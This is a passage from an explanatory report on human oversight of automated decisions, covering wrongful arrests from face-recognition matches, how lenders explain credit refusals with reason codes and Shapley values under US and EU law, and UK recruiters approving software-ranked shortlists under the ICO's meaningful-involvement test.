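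Fargo's police first defended their safeguards, but their chief later admitted mistakes. In a CNN report carried by KQ2, he said the department's leaders had not known about West Fargo's system and had since banned its use. West Fargo's police use Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos taken from the internet. Lipps sued Fargo and the detective for $10 million in September 2026.

### Warnings that officers do not follow

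Suppliers and police chiefs already warn against arresting people on the basis of a face-recognition match. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told CBS News that makers of the technology say it "does not and cannot produce matches". Jacksonville Beach's written policy calls search results "strictly investigative leads". Jacksonville's sheriff said he would probably kick out of his office anyone who offered him a face-recognition hit as grounds for an arrest, although his own agency supplied the "93% match".

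The Pinellas County sheriff operates the Florida system, which uses algorithms from the company Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The system's training materials warn about poor images but leave the user to decide whether two faces match, and they provide no procedure or minimum image quality for doing so. Jacksonville Beach's policy does not specify what evidence an officer needs before a line-up, or what to tell the judge about the search.

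A warning that a result is only a lead protects the supplier but gives officers no instructions for what to do next. Detroit's rules include such instructions. Even a one-line checklist could have helped in the cases of Dillon and Lipps if it had required officers to check whether the candidate could have been in the city where the crime took place on that day.

Officers who ignore the warnings may now have to pay damages. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Osorio, whose arrest is not among the 15 known cases, later showed he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge said the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He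 also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective immunity. According to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026), the liability of police in Reno, Nevada, in another wrongful-arrest case depends on training.

### Whether training makes people better at comparing faces

Federal agencies used face recognition for years with little training. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law-enforcement agencies that used commercial and non-profit face-recognition services. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that all seven had started using the services without requiring training. The six with available data ran about 60,000 searches while they had no training requirement. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 staff who had used one service had completed any training in face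 recognition.

The FBI began requiring training in December 2023. The investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement has had a process since June 2024 for limiting Clearview accounts to trained staff. Customs and Border Protection created an online course and stopped using the two services that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had examined there. As of January 2026, the Justice Department had not met two of GAO's recommendations on privacy.

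It is less clear that the new training will help. The FBI's must follow guidelines from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, whose members include police, passport and border agencies from several countries. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, noted that these guidelines cite no research showing that the recommended methods work. They then tested four courses typical of what agencies offer:

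| Course | People trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | No improvement |
| Half a day, in person | 204 Australian government staff | No improvement, but 93% thought they had improved |
| Three days, in person | 32 UK police officers and staff | Better on clear photos, but not on images like those in real cases |

After the three-day course, the UK trainees scored 72 per cent on the realistic images, while students without the training scored 71 per cent. The half-day course may do harm by making people more confident but no more accurate. These results concern the examiner's skill of comparing two faces, so they do not show that teaching detectives how little a lead proves, as Detroit does, is useless.

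Forensic examiners, who get longer training and mentoring, do better than novices but still make many mistakes. In a test modelled on choosing from a candidate list, students scored 46 per cent, forensic examiners 69 per cent and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, 76 per cent (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*). The study included only seven super-recognisers, too few to show that they were better than the examiners. The results still suggest that a police force could gain more by testing applicants for this ability than by sending existing staff on a short course.

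Some newer training looks more promising. Another course by Towler's team taught people to concentrate on the facial features that best reveal identity, such as the ears, and improved accuracy by 6 per cent, according to *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* likewise reports that attention to foreheads and ears particularly helps specialists reach correct decisions, but a hat or a blurred image can hide both features.

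### What defendants learn about the search

Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face-recognition search and replied with her name. The investigator told one county's police that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. He told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. According to Yu and Wessler, police concealed the search from the court when they applied for warrants.

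Each person in this chain passed on less than they had received, as the vendor and the council did in the housing example, so a judge could not have known there was a software result to question. A defendant who does find out may still get few details. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, said the software had matched him wrongly. The ACLU of Florida says he could not get enough information before his trial to challenge the system.

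In Detroit, detectives must now attach the lead report to any warrant request and give it to prosecutors if they bring charges. The report includes the original probe image, any changes the examiner made to it, anything that might make the result less reliable, and a statement that the result is not a positive identification. The settlement does not require police to give the report directly to the defendant, so defence lawyers may still depend on prosecutors to pass it on.

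### The case for using the tool

Police trying to identify a face on camera could publish the picture and ask whether anyone recognises it. Like checking a face-recognition match, this relies on people's judgement of faces. In tests, people comparing unfamiliar faces typically make mistakes 20 to 30 per cent of the time. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found in two experiments that seeing a computer's similarity scores made people more accurate, but the researchers had deliberately left out cases in which the computer was wrong.

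Officers can receive false matches even from algorithms that Naser and colleagues describe as highly precise. Accuracy on clear, front-facing photographs is a poor guide to accuracy on a grainy image taken from above, and even a very low false-match rate produces false candidates in a database of millions of faces.

The known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches, since the Florida system alone handles more than 8,000 a month. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than the known count, because Kimberlee Williams's arrest took nearly five years to become public, and people who never learn about a search cannot complain about it.

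The strongest argument for face recognition is that it can help solve serious crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. Detroit's police must report each year how many investigations it has assisted, but that total could include cases that a fingerprint would have solved the next day. A better test would compare similar cases with and without a face-recognition search, and count both the crimes police solved and the innocent people they investigated or arrested.

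## Lenders who must explain a refusal

Someone who is refused credit in the United States has a right to the specific reasons, and EU law gives a similar right when the decision is automated. Lenders have therefore had to work out how to turn a score into a few reasons that a bank employee can put in a letter. Those reasons can be calculated correctly and still mislead the applicant about why they were refused.

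### How a score reaches the employee

Some banks buy scores from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing, and others build their own model. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at institutions like the writers' employer, the US bank Wells Fargo. The bank takes the records of past customers, notes who defaulted within a period such as a year, and fits a model that predicts the probability of default. It then chooses a threshold for refusing applicants. The writers add that the real process is usually more complex, and that a person guided by the model may make the decision.

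The lender's employee typically sees a score, a recommendation and some reason codes. Reason codes are short explanations of the decision, each naming a factor that lowered the applicant's score, such as "proportion of credit limit used". If the score is clearly too low, the employee may only have to pass on the refusal. If it is in a "grey band" near the threshold, the employee reads the file and decides.

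A loan officer may be able to override an AI score. An undated article on the trade site BankersOnline advises lenders to document and explain every override, because overrides can add up to a pattern of discrimination. That extra work could make agreeing with the score the easier choice, so a bank could also ask staff for written reasons in a sample of the cases where they agreed.

### Points lost against a reference applicant

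A lender finds the reasons for a low score by comparing the refused applicant with a reference applicant it would have accepted. In a simple scorecard, each factor adds or subtracts points independently of the others. The lender works out how many points the applicant lost on each factor and lists the largest losses first.

Suppose a bank uses this formula and requires a score of at least 500:

score = 500 + 2 × years of credit history − percentage of credit limit used + 10 × income in tens of thousands of dollars

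An applicant has two years of credit history, uses 60 per cent of her credit limit and earns $30,000. Her score is 500 + 4 − 60 + 30 = 474, so the bank refuses her. The table compares her with a borderline applicant, who only just qualifies, and with the bank's average applicant.

| | Refused applicant | Borderline applicant | Points lost against borderline | Average applicant | Points lost against average |
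|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 2 years | 10 years | 16 | 12 years | 20 |
| Credit limit used | 60% | 50% | 10 | 30% | 30 |
| Income | $30,000 | $40,000 | 10 | $50,000 | 20 |
| Score | 474 | 510 | 36 | 544 | 70 |

The main reason a bank gives for refusing an applicant can depend on whom it compares her with. With the same record and the same scoring formula, her short credit history may rank first when the bank compares her with applicants who barely qualified, while her credit use ranks first when it compares her with its average applicant. Both calculations are correct, because in each one the points she loses on individual factors add up to the whole gap between her score and the comparison score.

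US law lets the bank choose which applicants to compare this woman with. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, publishes the official commentary on the rules. Its *Comment for 1002.9* allows a comparison either with applicants at or slightly above the minimum passing score or with all applicants. Two banks with the same formula could therefore lawfully give her different main reasons for the refusal.

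With three factors, the bank could list them all, and the order would hardly matter. But a real model may have dozens, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. The choice of reference can therefore determine which reasons she is given.

### What the employee needs to know

Suppose the applicant's letter lists her short credit history first, and she asks the employee what she would need to change. She missed the threshold by 26 points. If everything else stayed the same, she could make up the difference in any of three ways:

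- waiting until she had 15 years of credit history instead of two
- using 34 per cent of her limit instead of 60
- earning $56,000 instead of $30,000

Paying down her card is probably the quickest way for her to qualify, although credit use isn't the first reason in the letter. An employee who has only the reason codes would probably tell her to come back when her history is longer. She might then wait years when she could have qualified in months.

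To explain the refusal honestly, the employee needs to know the threshold, how far the applicant fell short, and whom the bank compared her with. The employee also needs a way to check what would have changed the result, because a list of points lost does not show this. The employee could then say that, compared with people who only just qualified, the applicant lost the most points for her short credit history, but that she would have qualified if she had used 34 per cent of her credit limit. The employee should not promise a loan next time, since the bank may change its threshold or the rest of the applicant's record may get worse.

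### Shapley values

Subtraction works in the example because an extra year of history adds two points to every applicant's score. In more complex models, the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose the bank adds a rule that takes another 12 points from anyone who has less than five years of history and uses more than 55 per cent of their limit. The refused applicant now scores 462, which is 48 points below the borderline applicant. She loses the extra 12 points because of her history and her credit use together, so the bank needs a way to divide them between the two factors.

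Nair and colleagues do this by starting with the reference applicant's record and replacing one factor at a time with the refused applicant's. If the bank replaces history first, the score falls by 16. Replacing credit use then takes off 22, because both conditions for the penalty are now met. If the bank replaces credit use first, the score falls by 10, and replacing history then takes off 28. Averaging the two orders gives:

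loss from history = (16 + 28) ÷ 2 = 22

loss from credit use = (22 + 10) ÷ 2 = 16

Income still accounts for 10 points, whatever the order, and the three losses add up to 48. These averages are called Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised the method in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint effort among its participants. With more factors, the bank averages over every possible order. Comparing an applicant with a single reference this way is called Baseline Shapley. It is practical because the bank only has to run its model on mixtures of the two records, though the number of mixtures doubles with each added factor.

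The choice of reference matters as much here as in the simple scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested this on simulated credit records with known default risks. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each applicant with 50 others who had only just passed.

Replacing a random selection of applicants who had just passed with those most similar to the refused applicant changed the main reason in 32 per cent of refusals. Replacing the model's predictions with the true risk, while keeping the same comparison group, changed it in about 7 per cent. The bank's choice of comparison group therefore affected the explanations far more than the model's mistakes did.

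One simulated applicant had a seriously overdue account and used 53 per cent of a $30,809 credit limit. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large. The contributions below are in log odds, the model's scale for risk, so a positive number counts against the applicant.

| | Compared with a random selection | Compared with similar applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit use in comparison group | 53% | 27% |
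| Share of comparison group with any overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of overdue accounts | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The overdue account explains more than the whole gap between the applicant and the random selection, because other parts of the record counted in the applicant's favour. Card borrowing becomes the main reason when the applicant is compared with people who also had overdue accounts.

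Length of credit history ranks second among the reasons for refusal in the random comparison, even though this applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. This happened because Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built their invented population so that newer borrowers were less risky at high levels of credit use. They warn that the result is not evidence that a long history is generally bad.

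The case still shows how an employee could misread a reason code. The CFPB's commentary allows a lender to name a factor without saying how it hurt the applicant, for example "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An employee who saw "length of credit history" on her screen would naturally assume the history was too short. A vendor could prevent this mistake by showing the direction of each effect beside the reason code.

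The simulation tested the calculations, not whether staff or applicants understand the results. The review by Raees and Papangelis found that experiments on AI advice in general have had mixed results, so a bank should not assume that an accurate list of factors will help. The bank could give employees twenty old refusals with their reason codes, ask what each applicant would have had to change, and check the answers against the model. It could also ask a few applicants the same question after they have read their letters.

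### Other ways a correct explanation misleads

Factors in a credit record often overlap. Suppose a model counts the same missed payment in two factors, each with a Shapley value of 12 points. Credit use, at 16 points, is then listed as the main reason for the refusal, although the missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 24. The bank can avoid this by grouping related factors and reporting their combined effect.

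Sudjianto and Burakov treat a card's balance, its limit and the percentage used as one group, because the percentage is the balance divided by the limit. Replacing only one of them would create a record that no real applicant could have. But grouping also hides whether a large loss from "card borrowing" means that the applicant's balance is too high or that her limit is too low, and she would respond to each differently.

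Overlap also makes a listed factor look like stronger evidence than it is. In the simulation, using less than 20 per cent of the limit looked like strong evidence of low risk on its own, but it added much less once the rest of the record was known, because people with little card debt also tended to have fewer missed payments. A loan officer reviewing a case in the grey band should not count low credit use, few missed payments and few recent applications as three independent points in the applicant's favour.

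Some reasons for a refusal are accurate but don't help the applicant. For example, she can't acquire ten years of credit history by next month. Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly compare a refused applicant with a reference applicant whose values are at or near the best possible, and that a median would arguably be more reasonable. The most helpful reference for the applicant is the nearest record that would have passed, because it shows the smallest changes she would have to make. The bank can also limit the search to factors she can change.

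This gives every refused applicant a different reference, which the bank may find hard to explain to customers who compare their letters. Advice about what to change cannot replace the reasons for the refusal. If a short credit history was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose it even though the applicant can do nothing about it.

Employees can also present a correlation as a cause. They can truthfully tell an applicant that using 60 per cent of their credit limit is part of why their score was too low, but the model does not support the claim that this use makes the applicant likely to default. Heavy card use may be a sign of something else, such as a lost job.

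Suppose a refused applicant's credit score would rise by 60 points if she borrowed from her brother to pay off her credit card. She would still owe just as much as before. The employee explaining the refusal can tell her what would raise her score, but should not suggest that it would necessarily make her a safer borrower.

### What US lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require US lenders to notify an applicant of a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. When lenders refuse credit, they must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, they cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet their internal standards.

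Under the CFPB's commentary, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". The housing officer who left out the tenant's change of bank account because it sounded silly would have broken this rule if she had been refusing a loan.

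The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with an employee's judgement:

- If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score.
- If the applicant passed the scoring stage but an employee then refused her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the score had used the same factors.
- If the score fell in the grey band and an employee then refused her, the reasons must come from both.

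Software can supply reason codes for the score, but not an employee's own reasons for turning someone down. The employee therefore has to record those reasons when she decides. If she waits until the applicant complains, she may be tempted to copy the codes from the screen, which could give the applicant a clear but false explanation.

A refusal letter may also contain two lists of reasons, one for the refusal and one for the applicant's credit score. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit checks. According to the commentary, disclosing these factors does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal. For example, the list for the score might include missed payments, while the lender refused the applicant because her income was too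 low for the loan. An employee who answers questions about the letter has to know which list is which.

The applicant usually cannot get the lender's reasons from the bureau. According to RegAlert, the notice must state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The lender is therefore responsible for explaining the refusal, even if it bought the score from someone else.

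The CFPB once gave more explicit guidance on AI. In a 2022 circular, it said that using a complex algorithm, including AI, did not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons for a refusal. In a 2023 circular, it said that lenders could not just tick a reason on the official sample form if that was not the real reason. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025.

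According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center responded with an article on how consumers' lawyers could still use such documents in court (NCLC, 2025).

The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models. The Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, still describes the sample forms as illustrative and possibly unsuitable for some lenders. The main duties that the circulars explained therefore remain, but lenders have lost a clear statement of how those duties apply to AI and may have less reason to fear CFPB enforcement.

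### When the bank cannot explain a score it bought

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom court papers call OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. The company told her the score and described its methods in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used or how much each counted. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

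The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It also gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information. The bank might have owed it, but generally would not have had the information to give.

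The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) closed this gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The Court of Justice also ruled that such scoring is prohibited in principle unless an exception applies, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The court left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

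A bank employee's signature on a refusal does not necessarily make the decision a human one. If she refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the score is still decisive. A bank that wants to rely on her judgement has to give her other evidence and the freedom to disagree with the score.

The ruling places the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score works, whereas US law places it on the lender the applicant deals with. Under the European approach, the duty is more likely to fall on someone who has the answer. But the applicant will probably ask the bank first, and an employee who has only the score can do little but refer her to the agency. The bank's contract should therefore require the agency to supply usable reasons.

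### The refused €10 phone contract

In a case from Vienna, the Court of Justice described what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The agency later gave CK information, including a score, that suggested her credit standing was very good. It said only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

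In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not given CK enough information. The agency provided nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision declined to act. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert. He advised that the agency should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He said it should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

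In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right under the GDPR to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result about them. This right is separate from the one in the EU's AI Act. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the GDPR right, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining.

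The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The invented bank would then tell the applicant that she would have qualified if she had used 34 per cent of her limit. This is more useful to her than the formula and avoids the problem of choosing a reference applicant. It does not tell her whether the agency's data was correct, but she can check that by using her separate right under the GDPR to see the data.

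The agency also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had given CK. Even a clear explanation of the wrong score would have been no use to her.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Scoring companies object that they make their money from formulas that competitors could copy. The Court of Justice agreed that trade secrets deserve protection, but ruled that a company cannot refuse outright to explain a score. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person who was scored may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

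This prevents a company from being the only judge of its own secrecy claim. But it may be too slow for someone who needs a phone or a loan. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision in CK's favour and the ruling from Luxembourg.

Much of the conflict disappears if the company does not have to disclose its formula, but even a simple explanation can reveal part of it. Suppose the invented bank tells its applicant all three ways she could have closed the 26-point gap. She or a competitor could work out from the letter that a year of credit history counts as much as two percentage points of credit use or $2,000 of income, which gives the relative weight of every factor. Explaining a model with hundreds of interacting factors would reveal much less, and the bank could protect a simple formula by telling her about only one or two realistic changes.

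Lenders can also object that people who understand a score will game it. A borrower who knows that credit use counts might pay off her card just before she applies, then run up the debt again. If many people did this, credit use would become a worse guide to who repays. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment does not discuss this objection.

The risk that applicants will game a credit model is greatest for factors they can change quickly, and small for past defaults or years of credit history. US lenders already have to name the factors behind a refusal, so secrecy offers them limited protection. A lender worried about borrowers who clear their card balances for a week could measure credit use over the previous six months and tell applicants so.

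## Recruiters who approve automated shortlists

A recruiter may have to turn down thousands of people for a hundred jobs, so many employers use software to score applications and have a recruiter approve the result. In its March 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*, the UK data protection regulator (the ICO) concluded that many employers were probably leaving some decisions entirely to the software, even though most of them believed that a person was deciding.

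### From application to rejection

Hiring tools differ, but a process like the ones in the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* runs roughly as follows:

1. The employer chooses the qualities it wants, such as adaptability, and how much each should count.
2. Applicants answer yes-or-no questions about basic requirements, such as the right to work in the UK. The wrong answer ends the application, so these are known as "kill questions".
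3. The remaining applicants send a CV, answer questions from a chatbot, or play games meant to measure skills and personality.
4. The tool compares each applicant with the chosen qualities and produces a "fit" score.
5. The tool emails a rejection to everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest.
6. A hiring manager invites the highest-ranked people to interview and rejects the others.

At step 5, nobody looks at the application before the email goes out. At step 6 the manager can usually open any file, but she starts at the top of the list and may stop once she has filled the interview slots. After that, a mistake can be reversed only if the candidate complains. The people who set the weights in step 1 influence every result, but they set them before anyone has applied, so they cannot notice a mistake about a particular applicant.

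A manager's ability to question a shortlist also depends on what the vendor shows her. *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms by the campaign group Privacy International, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones despite leaving out obvious information. The platforms offered little or no explanation of how they calculated the scores. A manager using such a platform cannot tell whether the difference between a 74 and a 72 means anything.

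### What employers told the regulator

The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected people by hand. But the *Meaningful human involvement* chapter of the ICO's report describes frequent signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers assessed the people they progressed but accepted the tool's results for the rest without checking them.

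In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all of them, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicks the button. Her training is correct, but she lacks the time to follow it, and the colours make it easy to choose which files to skip.

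The evidence is limited because the employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit or investigate them. The ICO also did not name the employers or tools, give a figure for "many", or examine what happened to candidates, so its report describes only potential harms. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than average, which suggests the problem is at least as common elsewhere.

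In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by the background-checking company Zinc, 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely, according to the ICO. Yet government research reported in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) found that 84 per cent of organisations using AI, for any purpose, say they check its outputs. Both findings could be true, since a manager who reads only the top of a ranked list can honestly say she checks the output.

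When the ICO audited suppliers of hiring tools in 2024, it noted that many had not designed or marketed their products to make decisions on their own. Employers have used them that way anyway. The ICO now expects vendors to review their designs and marketing, and says they may need to write new guidance for customers.

The employer is still legally responsible. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticises this kind of arrangement in AI generally, because developers can pass liability to organisations that know less about the system and are less able to prevent harm.

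### What candidates learn

Candidates usually know they are playing a game or talking to a chatbot, but not what the employer does with the result. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes an employer whose privacy policy said only that screening "may be automated". Other employers referred candidates to the vendor's policy, which could not explain how that employer used the score. The ICO saw no substantial evidence that employers explained the logic of their tools, and no evidence that they told candidates how accurate the tools were.

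Some employers offered rights that candidates could not easily use. One had an online form for requesting a human review but never pointed candidates to the policy that linked to it. Another used a chatbot to interview people and told them in a follow-up email that they could ask for human intervention, but the employer had no procedure for handling these requests.

Almost all the employers said that rejected candidates rarely questioned a decision. The ICO says its evidence cannot explain why. I would not take this as a sign that candidates were satisfied, because many did not know that an automated decision had been made.

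### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

Until this year, UK law banned solely automated decisions with significant effects unless a narrow exception applied. Since 5 February 2026 it has generally allowed them, provided that the organisation puts safeguards in place. The new rules are in the UK GDPR, the country's main data-protection law, which the official legislation site still lists as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016):

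- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes fit scores.
- Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An employer would generally need the candidate's explicit consent, or a legal or contractual need combined with a substantial public interest.
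- Article 22C requires four safeguards. The organisation must inform people about the decision, let them put their case, let them obtain human intervention, and let them contest the result.
- Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

A rejection can fall under these rules because it significantly affects someone's employment. In the ICO's view, rejections based on the kill questions fall outside them, because the tool only applies a fixed rule to a yes or no answer. But a fit score evaluates the person, so a rejection based on it is a decision even if a manager chose the pass mark.

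The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), sets out what a reviewer needs. For a recruiter, this comes to roughly the following:

- She can change the result herself, without a manager treating each override as a problem.
- She has the data behind the score, such as the candidate's answers, and takes it into account.
- She reviews the case before the decision takes effect, so the rejection email has to wait.
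- She has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

The 2020 guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute treated training implementers as good practice. Under the new draft, training also helps determine which legal rules apply. If a recruiter does not understand the tool well enough to disagree with its shortlists, her employer may be making solely automated decisions without realising. The draft also advises employers to record how the recruiter took part.

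The reviewer has to meet these conditions for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. None of the criteria sets a minimum time per application, which seems a serious omission, since even a trained recruiter with full authority can do little with an application in ten seconds.

The guidance is still a draft, and the ICO's consultation on it ran until 29 May 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon had expected the separate statutory code in 2026 (*Automated decision making*, 2026), but the regulator was still collecting evidence for it that October (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

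### Two recruiters with the same ranking

To illustrate the test, suppose a company's call centres in Leeds and Cardiff each have 400 applicants and can each interview 20. The same tool ranks the applicants for both centres.

The recruiter in Leeds sees the top 20 names with their scores and a button marked "approve". She can catch a score that is too high by removing someone who looks unsuitable, but she can't catch one that is too low, because that person is not on her screen. Like the students in Skitka's flight simulation whose aid failed to announce an event, she gets no prompt to look for what is missing.

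In Cardiff, the tool sends no rejections until the recruiter has finished her review. She reads the top 60 applications before she sees their scores or ranks, and notes whom she would interview. The tool has ranked one applicant 34th because he never used the words "customer service", although he spent three years answering a charity's helpline. She moves him into the top 20 and writes down why. At five minutes per application, her review takes five hours.

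Under the ICO's test, the software alone rejected 380 people in Leeds and 340 in Cardiff. The Cardiff recruiter was meaningfully involved in the decisions about everyone she read about, including the 40 she rejected. To bring all 400 Cardiff decisions outside the rules on automated decisions, she would have to read every application, which would take about 33 hours. Otherwise the company must give the 340 applicants rejected by the software alone the Article 22C safeguards.

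She could also read a random 20 of the 340. If two of them deserved an interview, the tool might have missed about 34 good candidates in that group, though a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate. This would be the easiest way for the company to check whether its pass mark is wrong, but it would not count as human involvement in the cases she left unread.

### Experiments with biased recommendations

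The Cardiff recruiter read the files before she saw the scores. Most tools show the score first, and an American experiment suggests that the order matters. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to choose candidates for 16 occupations. They had four minutes per scenario to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and a separate group had rated the four work histories as similarly good. The fifth was plainly unqualified.

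Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI. The researchers controlled how often these favoured white candidates. For the moderate level of bias, they copied the preferences of three real language models, which had favoured white candidates about three times in four. Because participants had to pick three people, they nearly always had to choose more from one racial group than the other. The table gives the estimated share of scenarios in which they chose more white candidates:

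| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 scenarios. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted a little when the bias was extreme. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor quality shifted towards them in some conditions.

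In any single scenario, a participant who could not choose between the four qualified candidates might reasonably have used the AI's recommendation to break the tie, since they were about equally good. The unfairness only becomes clear over many decisions, and each participant made just four. A recruiter who works through one shortlist is in much the same position. Even if she is well trained, she needs someone to compile figures on who passes and who fails across hundreds of applications. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) suggests that employers consider monthly bias reviews and ask vendors about their own testing.

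The study also tested something close to training. Half the participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in courses on unconscious bias. Taking the test first raised the selection of Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs by about 13 per cent and lowered the selection of Asian candidates for low-status jobs by about the same amount.

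This is weak support for bias training. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The researchers also report no significant change in how closely people followed the AI. The test may have made participants think about their own stereotypes without making them more suspicious of bias in the software.

The participants were not professional recruiters, although those with more hiring experience did no better. All the candidates were men. The researchers discarded 345 of the 2,300 trials, or 15 per cent, because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. They treated this as inattention, so the published results describe people who were reading fairly carefully, while people doing real screening are sometimes inattentive.

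Participants did not significantly favour either group when they chose without AI, but this does not show that recruiters are unbiased without it. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which CVs with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. They also say earlier research is inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. The most similar experiment, by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, had 260 participants and tested recommendations that favoured German or Turkish candidates.

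### Reviewing everyone or admitting automation

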